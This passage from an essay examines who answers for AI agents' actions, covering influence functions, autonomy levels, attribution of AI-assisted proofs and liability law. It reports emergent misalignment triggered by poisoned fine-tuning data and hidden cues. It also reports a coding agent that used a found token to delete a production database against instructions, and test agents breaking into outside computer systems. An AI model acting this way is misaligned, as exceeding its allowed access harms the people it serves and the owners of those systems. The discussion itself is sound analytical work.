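Tests also have to include the conditions that trigger the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked it to write its answers inside a Python template, the figure was 25 per cent. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to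 a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Few testers would think to ask about fishing unless they already suspected the fish recipes.

### How influence functions work

To trace an output to a training document, the most direct method is to remove the document, train the model again and see how the output's probability changes. Developers cannot afford to do this for every document in a large training set. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

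fall in log p(y) if z is removed ≈ (1/N) · g_y · H⁻¹ · g_z

Here y is the output, z is the document and N is the number of documents. The gradient g_z measures how the loss on the document changes with each weight, and therefore how the document pulled on the weights in training. H measures how steeply that pull changes as the weights move, which determines how far they would shift if the pull were removed. The gradient g_y converts that shift into a change in the loss on the output.

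Suppose a very small model has one weight and has to learn only what people do after a failed login. It trains on 100 stories. In 20 of them someone uses a spare key, and in 80 someone asks for help. After training, it gives the spare key a probability of 0.20. For a model of this type, the gradient for a spare-key story is 0.20 − 1 = −0.8, both as a training document and as an output, and H is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The estimated effect of removing one spare-key story is therefore

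(1/100) × (−0.8) × (−0.8) / 0.16 = 0.04

If the logarithm falls by 0.04, the probability drops from 0.20 to about 0.192. Retraining on the other 99 stories gives 19/99, which is also about 0.192. For a story about asking for help, the same formula gives −0.01, so removing one such story would make the spare key slightly more likely.

Adding up these effects works less well when several stories go at once.

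| Spare-key stories removed | Estimated probability of using the key | Probability after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| 10 | 0.134 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 0.090 | 0 |

The model would never use the key if the whole group of stories were removed, even though removing any one of them would have little effect. The formula does not capture this because it gives the twentieth removal the same effect as the first.

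### What tracing has found in large models

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues did so for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They scored 5 million training documents for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. One factual question asked for the world's tallest mountain, and some mathematical ones asked for the slope of a line between two points.

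For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared in 7 per cent of cases for the smaller model and never for the larger. The most influential documents for the mathematical questions tended to show how to do such a problem, in a formula or a piece of code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers. On average, each document also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones.

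The two models therefore seem to have learned a procedure from many documents and applied it to new numbers. But Ruis and colleagues did not find that influence was spread more evenly across documents when the models reasoned. In the larger model, the top documents had a slightly greater share of the total influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones, though this may be noise. The 5 million documents were only a sample, and the study left out the later training in which the models learned to follow instructions. The questions were also much simpler than the tasks a coding agent does.

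*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three methods of calculating influence identify the training sentences that taught a model a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The researchers trained pairs of small language models, one on all the data and the other on everything except the sentences containing the fact or pattern. When only the first model learned it, they knew which sentences had taught it. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern, and the results varied with the method and the size of the model.

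The formula also assumes that training ran until the loss could fall no further, but developers of language models usually stop before then. Retraining a model with different random numbers can change its output more than removing one document does. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing documents or changing their weight. A newer method called MAGIC computes influence exactly, but according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it must work backwards through the entire training run for each prediction.

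Combined skills may be especially hard to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues could check their methods only because they chose facts and patterns that particular sentences teach. They point out that a model may build an ability out of other things it has learned, in which case no one can isolate it by removing a set of sentences. They cite an experiment in which Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald deleted every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model still learned that such phrases are acceptable, because it had seen related ones.

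The behavior of an agent trained with reinforcement learning is also harder to trace because the agent learned much of it from its own attempts. To explain why it looked for a spare key, investigators would need records of those attempts and the rewards they earned, and few developers publish either. Investigators can more easily test what the agent's surroundings contributed, by rerunning it many times without the stray token in the file and counting how often it still deletes anything.

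### Whether thinly spread influence sets an act

Suppose investigators had perfect tools and found that an agent's unexpected act depended slightly on each of a million documents. A defender of the design argument could say that the designers set the act because they chose every document, while an opponent could say that the agent must have put the act together because no document contained it. Both infer too much from the fact that the influence was spread over so many documents.

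An influence score measures a document's effect on a model, but it doesn't show whether someone chose the document for that effect, which is what matters here. A company might write a million stories that each make a model very slightly more likely to recommend the company's products. Each story would have a tiny influence, but the company would have intended the result and largely controlled it. An act might instead depend heavily on a single web page that the developers collected without reading, and they would not have intended that act.

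An agent's output isn't necessarily new just because each training document had little influence on it. A model that repeats a proverb found on a million pages is copying, even though it hardly depends on any one of them. Evidence that a model combined what it learned has to come from what the influential documents contain. Ruis and colleagues found some evidence of this, since the influential documents in their study showed the method and usually didn't contain the answer.

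When developers gather a vast range of text for general purposes, finding that many documents each had a small influence on an act is good evidence that the developers caused it, but poor evidence that they set it in any stronger sense. They might still have foreseen the act if the documents had something noticeable in common. All 20 of the spare-key stories teach the same lesson, for example, and a developer could have searched for stories like them without knowing how much each one mattered.

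### When repeated surprises become foreseeable

Hunter and colleagues write that researchers have "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalise. This is a reason to expect more surprises, but it helps developers only if the surprises share something that people can test for or prevent.

Emergent misalignment has become foreseeable in stages. Before 2025, a company that trained a model on flawed code had little reason to test it with questions about history or medicine. Betley and colleagues then published results that gave companies a reason to do so. Dubiński and colleagues later showed that harmless-looking questions can miss the problem, so a careful company should also ask questions that resemble the training data. Even with these findings, the company could not predict a particular answer.

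OpenAI's experience with calculator hacking shows that a developer can foresee a kind of behaviour without knowing how common it will be. The company could watch for the behaviour in GPT-5.4 because GPT-5.1 had already shown it. But if OpenAI had decided that 1.7 cases per 100,000 were too few to worry about, it would have relied on a number that turned out to be badly wrong. A developer in that position should not put much trust in an estimate of the behaviour's rate.

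Designers can't feasibly test every combination of tools for an agent that has many. Fifty tools make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and there are more cases to test once the order in which the agent uses them and what it finds along the way are included. But once designers have recognised a kind of surprise, they can often deal with every case of it at once, as a firm does when it keeps credentials out of the files its agents read.

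## How to tell human adjustment from an agent's own contribution

Human adjustment is any human change to data, rewards, prompts, tools, intermediate steps or choice of outputs that alters what an agent produces. For example, a firm that keeps credentials out of its agents' files changes what those agents will do without telling them anything. Most human adjustment is ordinary engineering, but it rarely shows in the finished result, so outsiders may credit an agent with an idea that came largely from people.

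### Where people can adjust an agent

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to reduce missed appointments. The agent works out that patients who come by bus tend to miss appointments during storms. Each evening it checks the weather forecast against the bus timetable and offers those patients a telephone appointment instead. Its makers announce that nobody told it to look at the weather, which could be true even if people had supplied much of the idea.

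Programmers could have set the agent's behaviour during training. Their data might have included articles that blame bad weather for missed appointments, so that the agent only repeated an explanation it seemed to discover. They might have rewarded the agent for consulting outside sources, and the resulting habit would later look like curiosity. They might also have written fifty model answers in which an assistant checks conditions outside the building before changing a schedule, and used them for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. None of this would appear in the record of the agent's work at the hospital.

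People make other adjustments when the agent starts work. The prompt might include the line "think about how patients get here", which doesn't mention the weather but makes it easy to think of. The choice of tools can be an even stronger hint. An agent with only a booking system, a forecast and a bus timetable has one possible group of three tools, while an agent with fifty tools has thousands.

An engineer may also *correct the agent during a run*. If she sees it drafting reminder messages, she might stop it and type "we already do that, try something else". After three or four such corrections, the agent has run out of obvious answers. The engineer never suggested the right answer, and she may sincerely believe that the agent found it alone.

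After the runs, someone *chooses among the finished outputs*. If the agent produces the weather plan once in 200 runs on average, a team has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 200 runs. Someone then has to recognise that this plan is better than the others. By Turing's way of counting, picking one plan out of 200 can supply as much information as between seven and eight yes-or-no answers. The public never sees the rejected plans, so it may also overestimate how likely the agent is to do as well next time.

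### Three measures of operational autonomy

Russell and Norvig's textbook definition contrasts a designer's prior knowledge with what a system has perceived and learned, and it covers some of these adjustments. It is easy to apply to Samuel's checkers program, because he wrote down which features of a position might matter, but harder to apply to the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. That agent found the error message and the token by itself, but it could use a token only because of its training. Anthropic chose the training text without being able to read it all, so it is unclear whether the knowledge in that text counts as the designer's.

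In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | What happens at a login the agent can't pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | The user deals with it |
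| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent tells the user, who decides what to do |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and works | The agent asks the user for help |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on important actions and removes obstacles | The agent asks for the password |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The agent keeps trying, or finds a way to avoid the login |

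Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator may have a lot if it runs all day without supervision.

When the login failed, the PocketOS agent behaved as if it were at level 5, because it looked for another way to continue without asking anyone. Its designers had probably intended a lower level, since both Cursor and PocketOS had written instructions against destructive commands. An agent can therefore act with more autonomy than its designers intended, and a grade based on the design would not show this.

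Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, looks at authority instead. On this theory, an agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it. A mandate is an authorisation that sets out what the agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it. The origin of the agent's goals doesn't matter, so a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous even if people gave it the goal of winning. A coding agent that works for a developer is "delegated". An autonomous agent may still have an owner who can switch it off, because Ferreira does not count that power as a mandate.

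The PocketOS agent acted under delegated authority throughout, because the firm could withdraw that authority at any time. Ferreira writes that a system can "lose agency" if its behaviour drifts outside what people authorised. On that account, the deletion showed a loss of agency rather than independence.

The three criteria give different results because each depends on a different fact about the agent. If Crane had approved every command, the agent would have dropped to level 4 or below, but it would have relied on the same knowledge and worked under the same mandate. If PocketOS had described the token and its powers in the prompt, the agent would have relied more on what its designers knew, and nothing else would have changed. If the firm had closed and left the agent running on a forgotten server, the agent would have become autonomous in Ferreira's sense without any change in how it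 worked.

None of them would reveal everything people did for the hospital agent. Feng and colleagues grade the user's role, so an agent could reach level 5 even if its makers had rehearsed it thoroughly. Russell and Norvig would presumably treat the engineer's typed corrections as something the agent perceived. A hospital could also hold the same mandate over an agent that found the plan unaided and one that copied it. We need to examine a particular result to find out how much people contributed to it.

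### Changing one input at a time

The most direct way to do this is to change one human input, run the agent again and see whether the result survives. An agent's runs vary, so the comparison has to be between rates:

effect of an input = P(result with the input) − P(result with a substitute)

Suppose the hospital agent produces the weather plan in 16 of 20 runs when its prompt includes a hint to think about how patients get there, but in only 3 of 20 when a line about politeness replaces the hint. The hint then accounts for most of the agent's success. If the number had fallen only to 13, the difference could easily have been luck.

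Replacing an input is usually better than removing it, because removing the electricity or the hospital's request would also prevent the plan, even though neither pointed to the weather. A good substitute does the same job as the original and lacks only the idea in question. For the tools, investigators might add forty others so that the forecast no longer stands out.

They can test the agent's contribution in the same way, by keeping every human input and swapping in a weaker model. If the plan disappears, the original model contributed something that those inputs did not contain.

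Feng and colleagues propose a related procedure called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts some tasks alone. If it doesn't succeed often enough, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects, and then with progressively more help. The amount of help it needs determines its level. This is a sensible way to measure how much help an agent needs from its user, but it leaves out what the developers did in training. It also measures success at a task, and an agent might succeed alone by a different route from the one it took with help.

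Joint causes are a more basic problem for any test of this kind. Suppose the agent finds the weather plan in 80 per cent of runs when it has both the hint and the forecast, and in 5 per cent when it lacks either or both. Replacing either one lowers the rate by 75 percentage points. The two drops add up to 150 points, although there were only 80 to explain. We could credit each with half of the 75-point gain, but that split would be a convention rather than a result of the experiment. The same problem arises when dividing credit between people and the agent, because a hint is useless to a model that can't act on it.

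People may also have supplied the same idea twice. If the fine-tuning examples and the prompt both point to the weather, the agent will still produce the plan when investigators replace only one of them, so it will seem to need neither. Investigators would have to replace both at once to discover that it needs one or the other.

Testing every combination of inputs is expensive. Seven inputs, each either original or replaced, make 128 combinations, or 2,560 runs if each combination is run 20 times. Three of the seven inputs are used in training, so investigators would also need to train eight separate models. Small models would cost less, but emergent misalignment appeared much more consistently in large models, so results from small ones may be misleading.

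Some inputs can't be taken back. An engineer who has seen the weather plan can no longer guide the agent as she did before. If the developers publish the plan and later models train on it, those models won't have to find it themselves. The test therefore works best when developers have kept the original model and a full record of what people told it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every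 step was valid.

The most direct evidence of who did what is Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he had the two of them working on combining "two quite different ideas" from a toy setting, a simplified problem used to try out a method, and that he then guided them to the right situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

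Alpöge gives one example of what Claude added. Mathematicians already had a proof of a similar hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. That proof uses multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. For instance, (x − 1)³ is zero three times at x = 1, and we can detect this by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because we can't differentiate them in the ordinary way. The ideas in the toy setting led the pair to try a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift imitating multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge says that tens of such things happened.

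Alpöge seems to have chosen the main combination, and Claude seems to have found many of the smaller ones that made it work. In a passage of the announcement that Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, Alpöge says he secretly planned as a student to attempt the problem decades later, and tried to learn every tool he might later recognise in it. He works for the company that sells Claude, so his praise of it calls for some caution, but he also gives away credit he could have kept.

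Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof on its own. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports more cautiously that the result "seems to have required" the expertise of its human guide, unlike other recent results from AI. Alpöge's account is good evidence that he guided Claude, but weaker evidence that Claude would have failed without him, because useful guidance can speed up work that would have succeeded anyway.

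Anthropic could investigate how much Alpöge contributed by giving the same model the bare problem, then the problem with his two ideas, and then both ideas with the situation he guided it to. It would need a copy of the model that had never trained on the proof and had no access to the web. Even then, it would be hard to separate Alpöge's skill from his resources. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI systems and how much from better models and more computing power, but suspects some of both. To separate them, other mathematicians would have to attempt comparable problems with the same model and budget.

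Work by a rival company, OpenAI, may be another joint cause, as necessary as anything Alpöge typed. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement's timeline begins on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis.

We can be more confident that he needed Claude. He had planned to spend decades preparing, and he writes that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had imagined as a student. He very probably would not have worked all of it out alone in six weeks.

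### The algorithm for 3-SAT

Anthropic reports much less human involvement in another result, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. In an everyday version, a host has a list of possible guests and many conditions, each requiring at least one of three things, such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes". The problem is to decide whether any guest list meets every condition. With n people there are 2ⁿ possible lists, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred people. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, any method's running time must multiply by some fixed factor for each person added.

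*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the exponential time hypothesis by giving a subexponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT. The abstract credits the discovery to "an internal research Claude model". According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), the paper states that the model found the core algorithm without human intervention.

People also seem to have done little at the later stages. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper's description of its Lean proof as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models". Anthropic posted the paper on Hexagon, a mathematics research website where contributors must disclose how much of a text AI wrote and how much of it they understand. This paper is labelled "primarily AI-generated text", with human understanding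 of "some parts". That supports the company's account, since people who understand only parts of a proof are unlikely to have supplied its central idea.

"No human intervention" still covers only some of the stages at which people can adjust an agent. Anthropic's staff trained the model, and somebody presumably decided that it should work on 3-SAT. They might also have given it many other famous problems and announced only the ones it solved. That would make the model look more reliable than it is, but it would not make people the source of the algorithm. Lean can reject an invalid proof without human help, whereas picking the weather plan out of 200 takes judgement.

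OpenAI announced its own refutation of the hypothesis on the same day. This resembles a rerun with almost every human input changed, because a different company had chosen the model's data, rewards and prompts. The refutation therefore probably did not depend on a hint from one team. The comparison is imperfect, since both models had presumably learned from much of the same published research, and either company might have heard what the other was doing.

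A paper's byline is a poor guide to human input. Quanta Magazine reports that for papers on AI-produced results, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, OpenAI uses the company's name, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. The same result, obtained in the same way, would therefore have a different kind of byline at each company. Some people also hide what AI did for them, which makes a result look less autonomous than it was. About half of new mathematics papers disclose help from AI, and Quanta believes the share that used it is substantially higher.

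Human work in the training data raises a separate question about credit. In an earlier result, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta, observed that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought no human should get credit for the solution. Similarly, when mathematicians build on published theorems, we credit them for the new result. The case would be different if OpenAI had chosen the human mathematics the model used because it knew this would lead to the answer.

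### Routine code changes

Most of what agents produce is much more routine than these proofs. Suppose a software company finds that AI wrote most of its code last month, but that a person had to steer or contribute to 90 per cent of the code changes. Either finding alone would be misleading. The company could truthfully announce that AI writes most of its code without mentioning that its engineers make most of the decisions.

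The 90 per cent is the share of changes in which people took part, so it doesn't measure how much they did. An engineer who redesigns a change counts the same as one who tells the agent which of two names to use. People probably influenced the other 10 per cent too, by deciding what the software was for and writing much of the code around it.

A counterfactual test would be far easier here than for the Riemann proof, because code changes are numerous, mostly short, and often come with automatic tests. The company could sample changes that engineers had steered, return each project to its earlier state, and let the agent finish alone. Reviewers could then compare the two versions without knowing which was which.

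## Whether designers must have set an action to answer for it

Even if investigators knew exactly what people and an agent each contributed to a result, they would still have to decide who should answer for it. People often answer for things they did not set. If a delivery driver runs a red light at work, his employer usually has to pay for the damage, even though nobody at the firm told him to, wanted him to or knew he would. If a ship runs aground while its captain is asleep, she has to explain to an inquiry how it happened. Both the employer and the captain may be blameless. Paying, explaining and taking the blame are different ways of answering for something, and they have different conditions.

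### Four responsibility gaps

Matthias's responsibility gap concerned blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that AI can open three more gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who can fairly take the blame for a wrong | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
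| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient what lies behind a diagnosis she made with an AI system |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A contractor cannot or will not say why its software made mistakes about welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effects on users' privacy are not her concern |

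These gaps can also arise without machines that learn. A large bureaucracy can harm someone through many small faults, none serious enough to blame anyone for. Philosophers called this the problem of many hands long before anyone used a language model. The PocketOS case was somewhat similar, because no one party had all the relevant information.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think Matthias dismissed blame too quickly. If a military commander knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission and it kills civilians, they say, we can blame him for that decision. The same goes for a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict what it will do. Neither has to foresee the particular deaths to be blamed. In a footnote, they are less sure about blaming developers, who often have less say in whether anyone uses the technology.

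This reasoning works only if someone knew, or should have known, about the danger. The engineers whose agent arranged deliveries around customers' holidays had no reason to think that burglars would learn anything from the schedule. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would probably accept that nobody was to blame. They point out that society tolerates bridges sometimes collapsing even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while its meaning for AI is still disputed. They don't want engineers to settle that dispute alone.

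### Meaningful human control

Their own answer is a standard called meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio had earlier developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. It sets two conditions for the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations around an AI system. *Tracking* requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. *Tracing* requires that for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design or use understands what the system can and can't do, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for the action. The organisation has to make sure there is such a person before the action occurs.

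Neither condition requires anyone to specify or foresee each act. A self-driving car in its own lane, with signs it can read, might meet both conditions without a supervisor. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that the same is true of systems that can reprogram themselves, because it may be impossible to show that such a system still responds to people's reasons.

They apply the standard to a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a pedestrian. The legal process focused on the operator in the car, who could have intervened. But Uber had chosen to test unready features on public roads, and the state's authorities had allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the authorities both deserve some of the blame and owe the victim's family an explanation.

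Meaningful human control does most to close the gap in active responsibility, because it sets out in advance what people need to understand and prevent. It can also close many gaps in culpability, since an organisation that meets the tracing condition always has someone who knew enough to be at fault if the system was used carelessly. It can't close all of them, because a person may understand an agent's general limits very well and still be unable to foresee the first harmful combination of a new kind.

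The two gaps in accountability close only partly. A developer can explain why she released an agent, how she tested it and which tools she gave it, but she may not be able to explain why it used one combination of skills rather than another. A public official who uses the agent has the same difficulty, and may also depend on a contractor that keeps its methods secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present their proposal as an outline for others to develop. It is more convincing as a list of what organisations should arrange than as a method for assigning blame when they fail to do so.

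They also warn against relying on law alone. A rule that settles only who pays may do little to change how a company behaves if it can easily afford to pay, and courts cannot punish risky work that has not yet harmed anyone. Still, victims need compensation even when nobody deserves blame, and legislators have begun to address the possibility that a company will blame its machine.

### Barring the autonomy defence

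Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending against a civil claim by arguing that the system acted on its own. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies.

The legislature was acting in advance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, reports no case in which a defendant had won with such an argument. Its example of a failed attempt is a case against Air Canada, whose chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".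 A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text protects the kinds of evidence they worried about. One supporter also stressed that the bill does not make a case easier to prove. The injured person still has to show, for example, that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

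The company with the delivery agent therefore could not defend itself in California by arguing that the agent picked the dates. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the burglaries. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, so this defence would be much weaker for a firm that left a powerful token where its agent could find it.

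Suppose a jury in a case like that of PocketOS assigned 50 per cent of the fault to the firm that used the agent, 30 per cent to the hosting company and 20 per cent to the model's maker. The jury would be comparing how far each fell short of reasonable care, not how much each contributed to the choice of command. The agent would have no share of the fault, although it sent the command.

### Products that surprise their makers

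The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes foresight even less important. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

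Article 7 requires courts judging this to consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. In the case of the toy robot that injures a child, which Popa took from Matthias, the family could get compensation under the directive without blaming anyone if the toy was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

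Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control, although countries may limit this defence. A company's own failure to foresee the defect is not enough. In Delacroix's terms, a trivial surprise would never excuse the manufacturer, and a non-trivial one would excuse it only until the relevant knowledge became available. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability on the ground that a defect appeared after the sale if it came from software or updates that the manufacturer still controlled.

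When a product's complexity makes proof difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the injured person shows that this is likely. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, so a firm in PocketOS's position could not use it to recover the cost of a lost database.

### Intent and the dispute of autumn 2026

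In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The disclosures started a dispute about whether the companies could be liable under existing American law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, while experts doubted that existing law covered such agents. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic had itself warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question.

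Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, saw little difficulty in holding companies responsible for what their agents do. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* quotes him comparing agents to tools on 25 September: "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. He thought companies described agents in human terms to avoid liability for outcomes they had caused. By the end of the month, the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

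Ferguson is right that a company cannot shift responsibility to its software. But his comparison describes a case in which someone gave the order, and there is no sign that anyone at these companies told an agent to enter another organisation's system. Two years earlier, he had objected when the FTC penalised Rytr for offering a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. There too, the obvious person to blame was the one who gave the tool its instructions. Neither example shows who is responsible when an agent is given a permitted task and chooses a forbidden way to do it.

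This difference matters in criminal law. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access computers without authorisation, and it repeatedly uses the words "knowingly" and "intentionally". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agrees that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators. But he told a Senate hearing on 30 September that hacking law is poorly suited to agents because it depends on intent. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) similarly summarises a federal appeals court ruling as meaning that an agent can't violate hacking law, but the person using it might.

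Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that, according to Ohm, replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of OpenAI's incident would make them read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. The substitution is effective because it adds a person who can form an intention, and American law can sometimes treat an employee's crime as the employer's. No settled rule does the same for an AI agent. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, that he expects it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company, even if the agent did something intentionally.

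Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that ignorance would become a weaker excuse with each incident, because only the first company could say it didn't know an agent might do this. His argument shows that companies can now foresee this kind of act. Federal prosecutors, however, must be ready to prove that a defendant knew, when the access took place, why it was unauthorised. A company that starts a test knowing that an agent might get out does not yet know that one is inside a particular stranger's system. Repeated incidents are therefore better evidence of carelessness or recklessness than of the knowledge this law requires.

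Civil claims can avoid much of this difficulty. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Ohm considered negligence, product liability and laws against unfair business practices as possible routes. Ohm also urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay whether or not it was careless. An advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking the court to forbid further intrusions but not seeking damages. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

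Senator Josh Hawley, who led the hearing, wanted legislation to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the bill Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy were planning would also bring criminal penalties for developers whose agents commit hacking. A test of recklessness would suit these cases better than a test of intent, because a developer can recklessly ignore a known kind of danger without choosing or expecting any particular act by the agent.

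### How people divide causation

If such claims reach a jury, jurors' everyday ideas about causes may influence the result. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on these ideas with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to a theft from bank accounts. Participants then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how far each caused the loss and how much blame each deserved.

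In one experiment, just over 50 people read each of three versions of a scenario. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack. In the third, the AI decided for itself that it wanted power, then decided that it needed money, and then hacked the accounts.

| Who chose what | Causation: AI | Causation: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
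|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The user's rating for causation fell by 31 points when the AI chose the means. But the user's conduct also changed, from ordering a crime in the first version to making an innocent request in the second, so participants may have been judging the user's guilt rather than responding to the AI's greater autonomy. The second and third versions are a better test of autonomy because the user is innocent in both. Between those versions, whether the AI had a goal of its own, which Totschnig considers very important, made almost no difference to these participants' ratings.

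The AI also scored lower for causation than a person in the same role. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack, the person scored over 90 and the AI under 30. In the original version, the AI that chose to hack scored 79.5 and the user 50.9.

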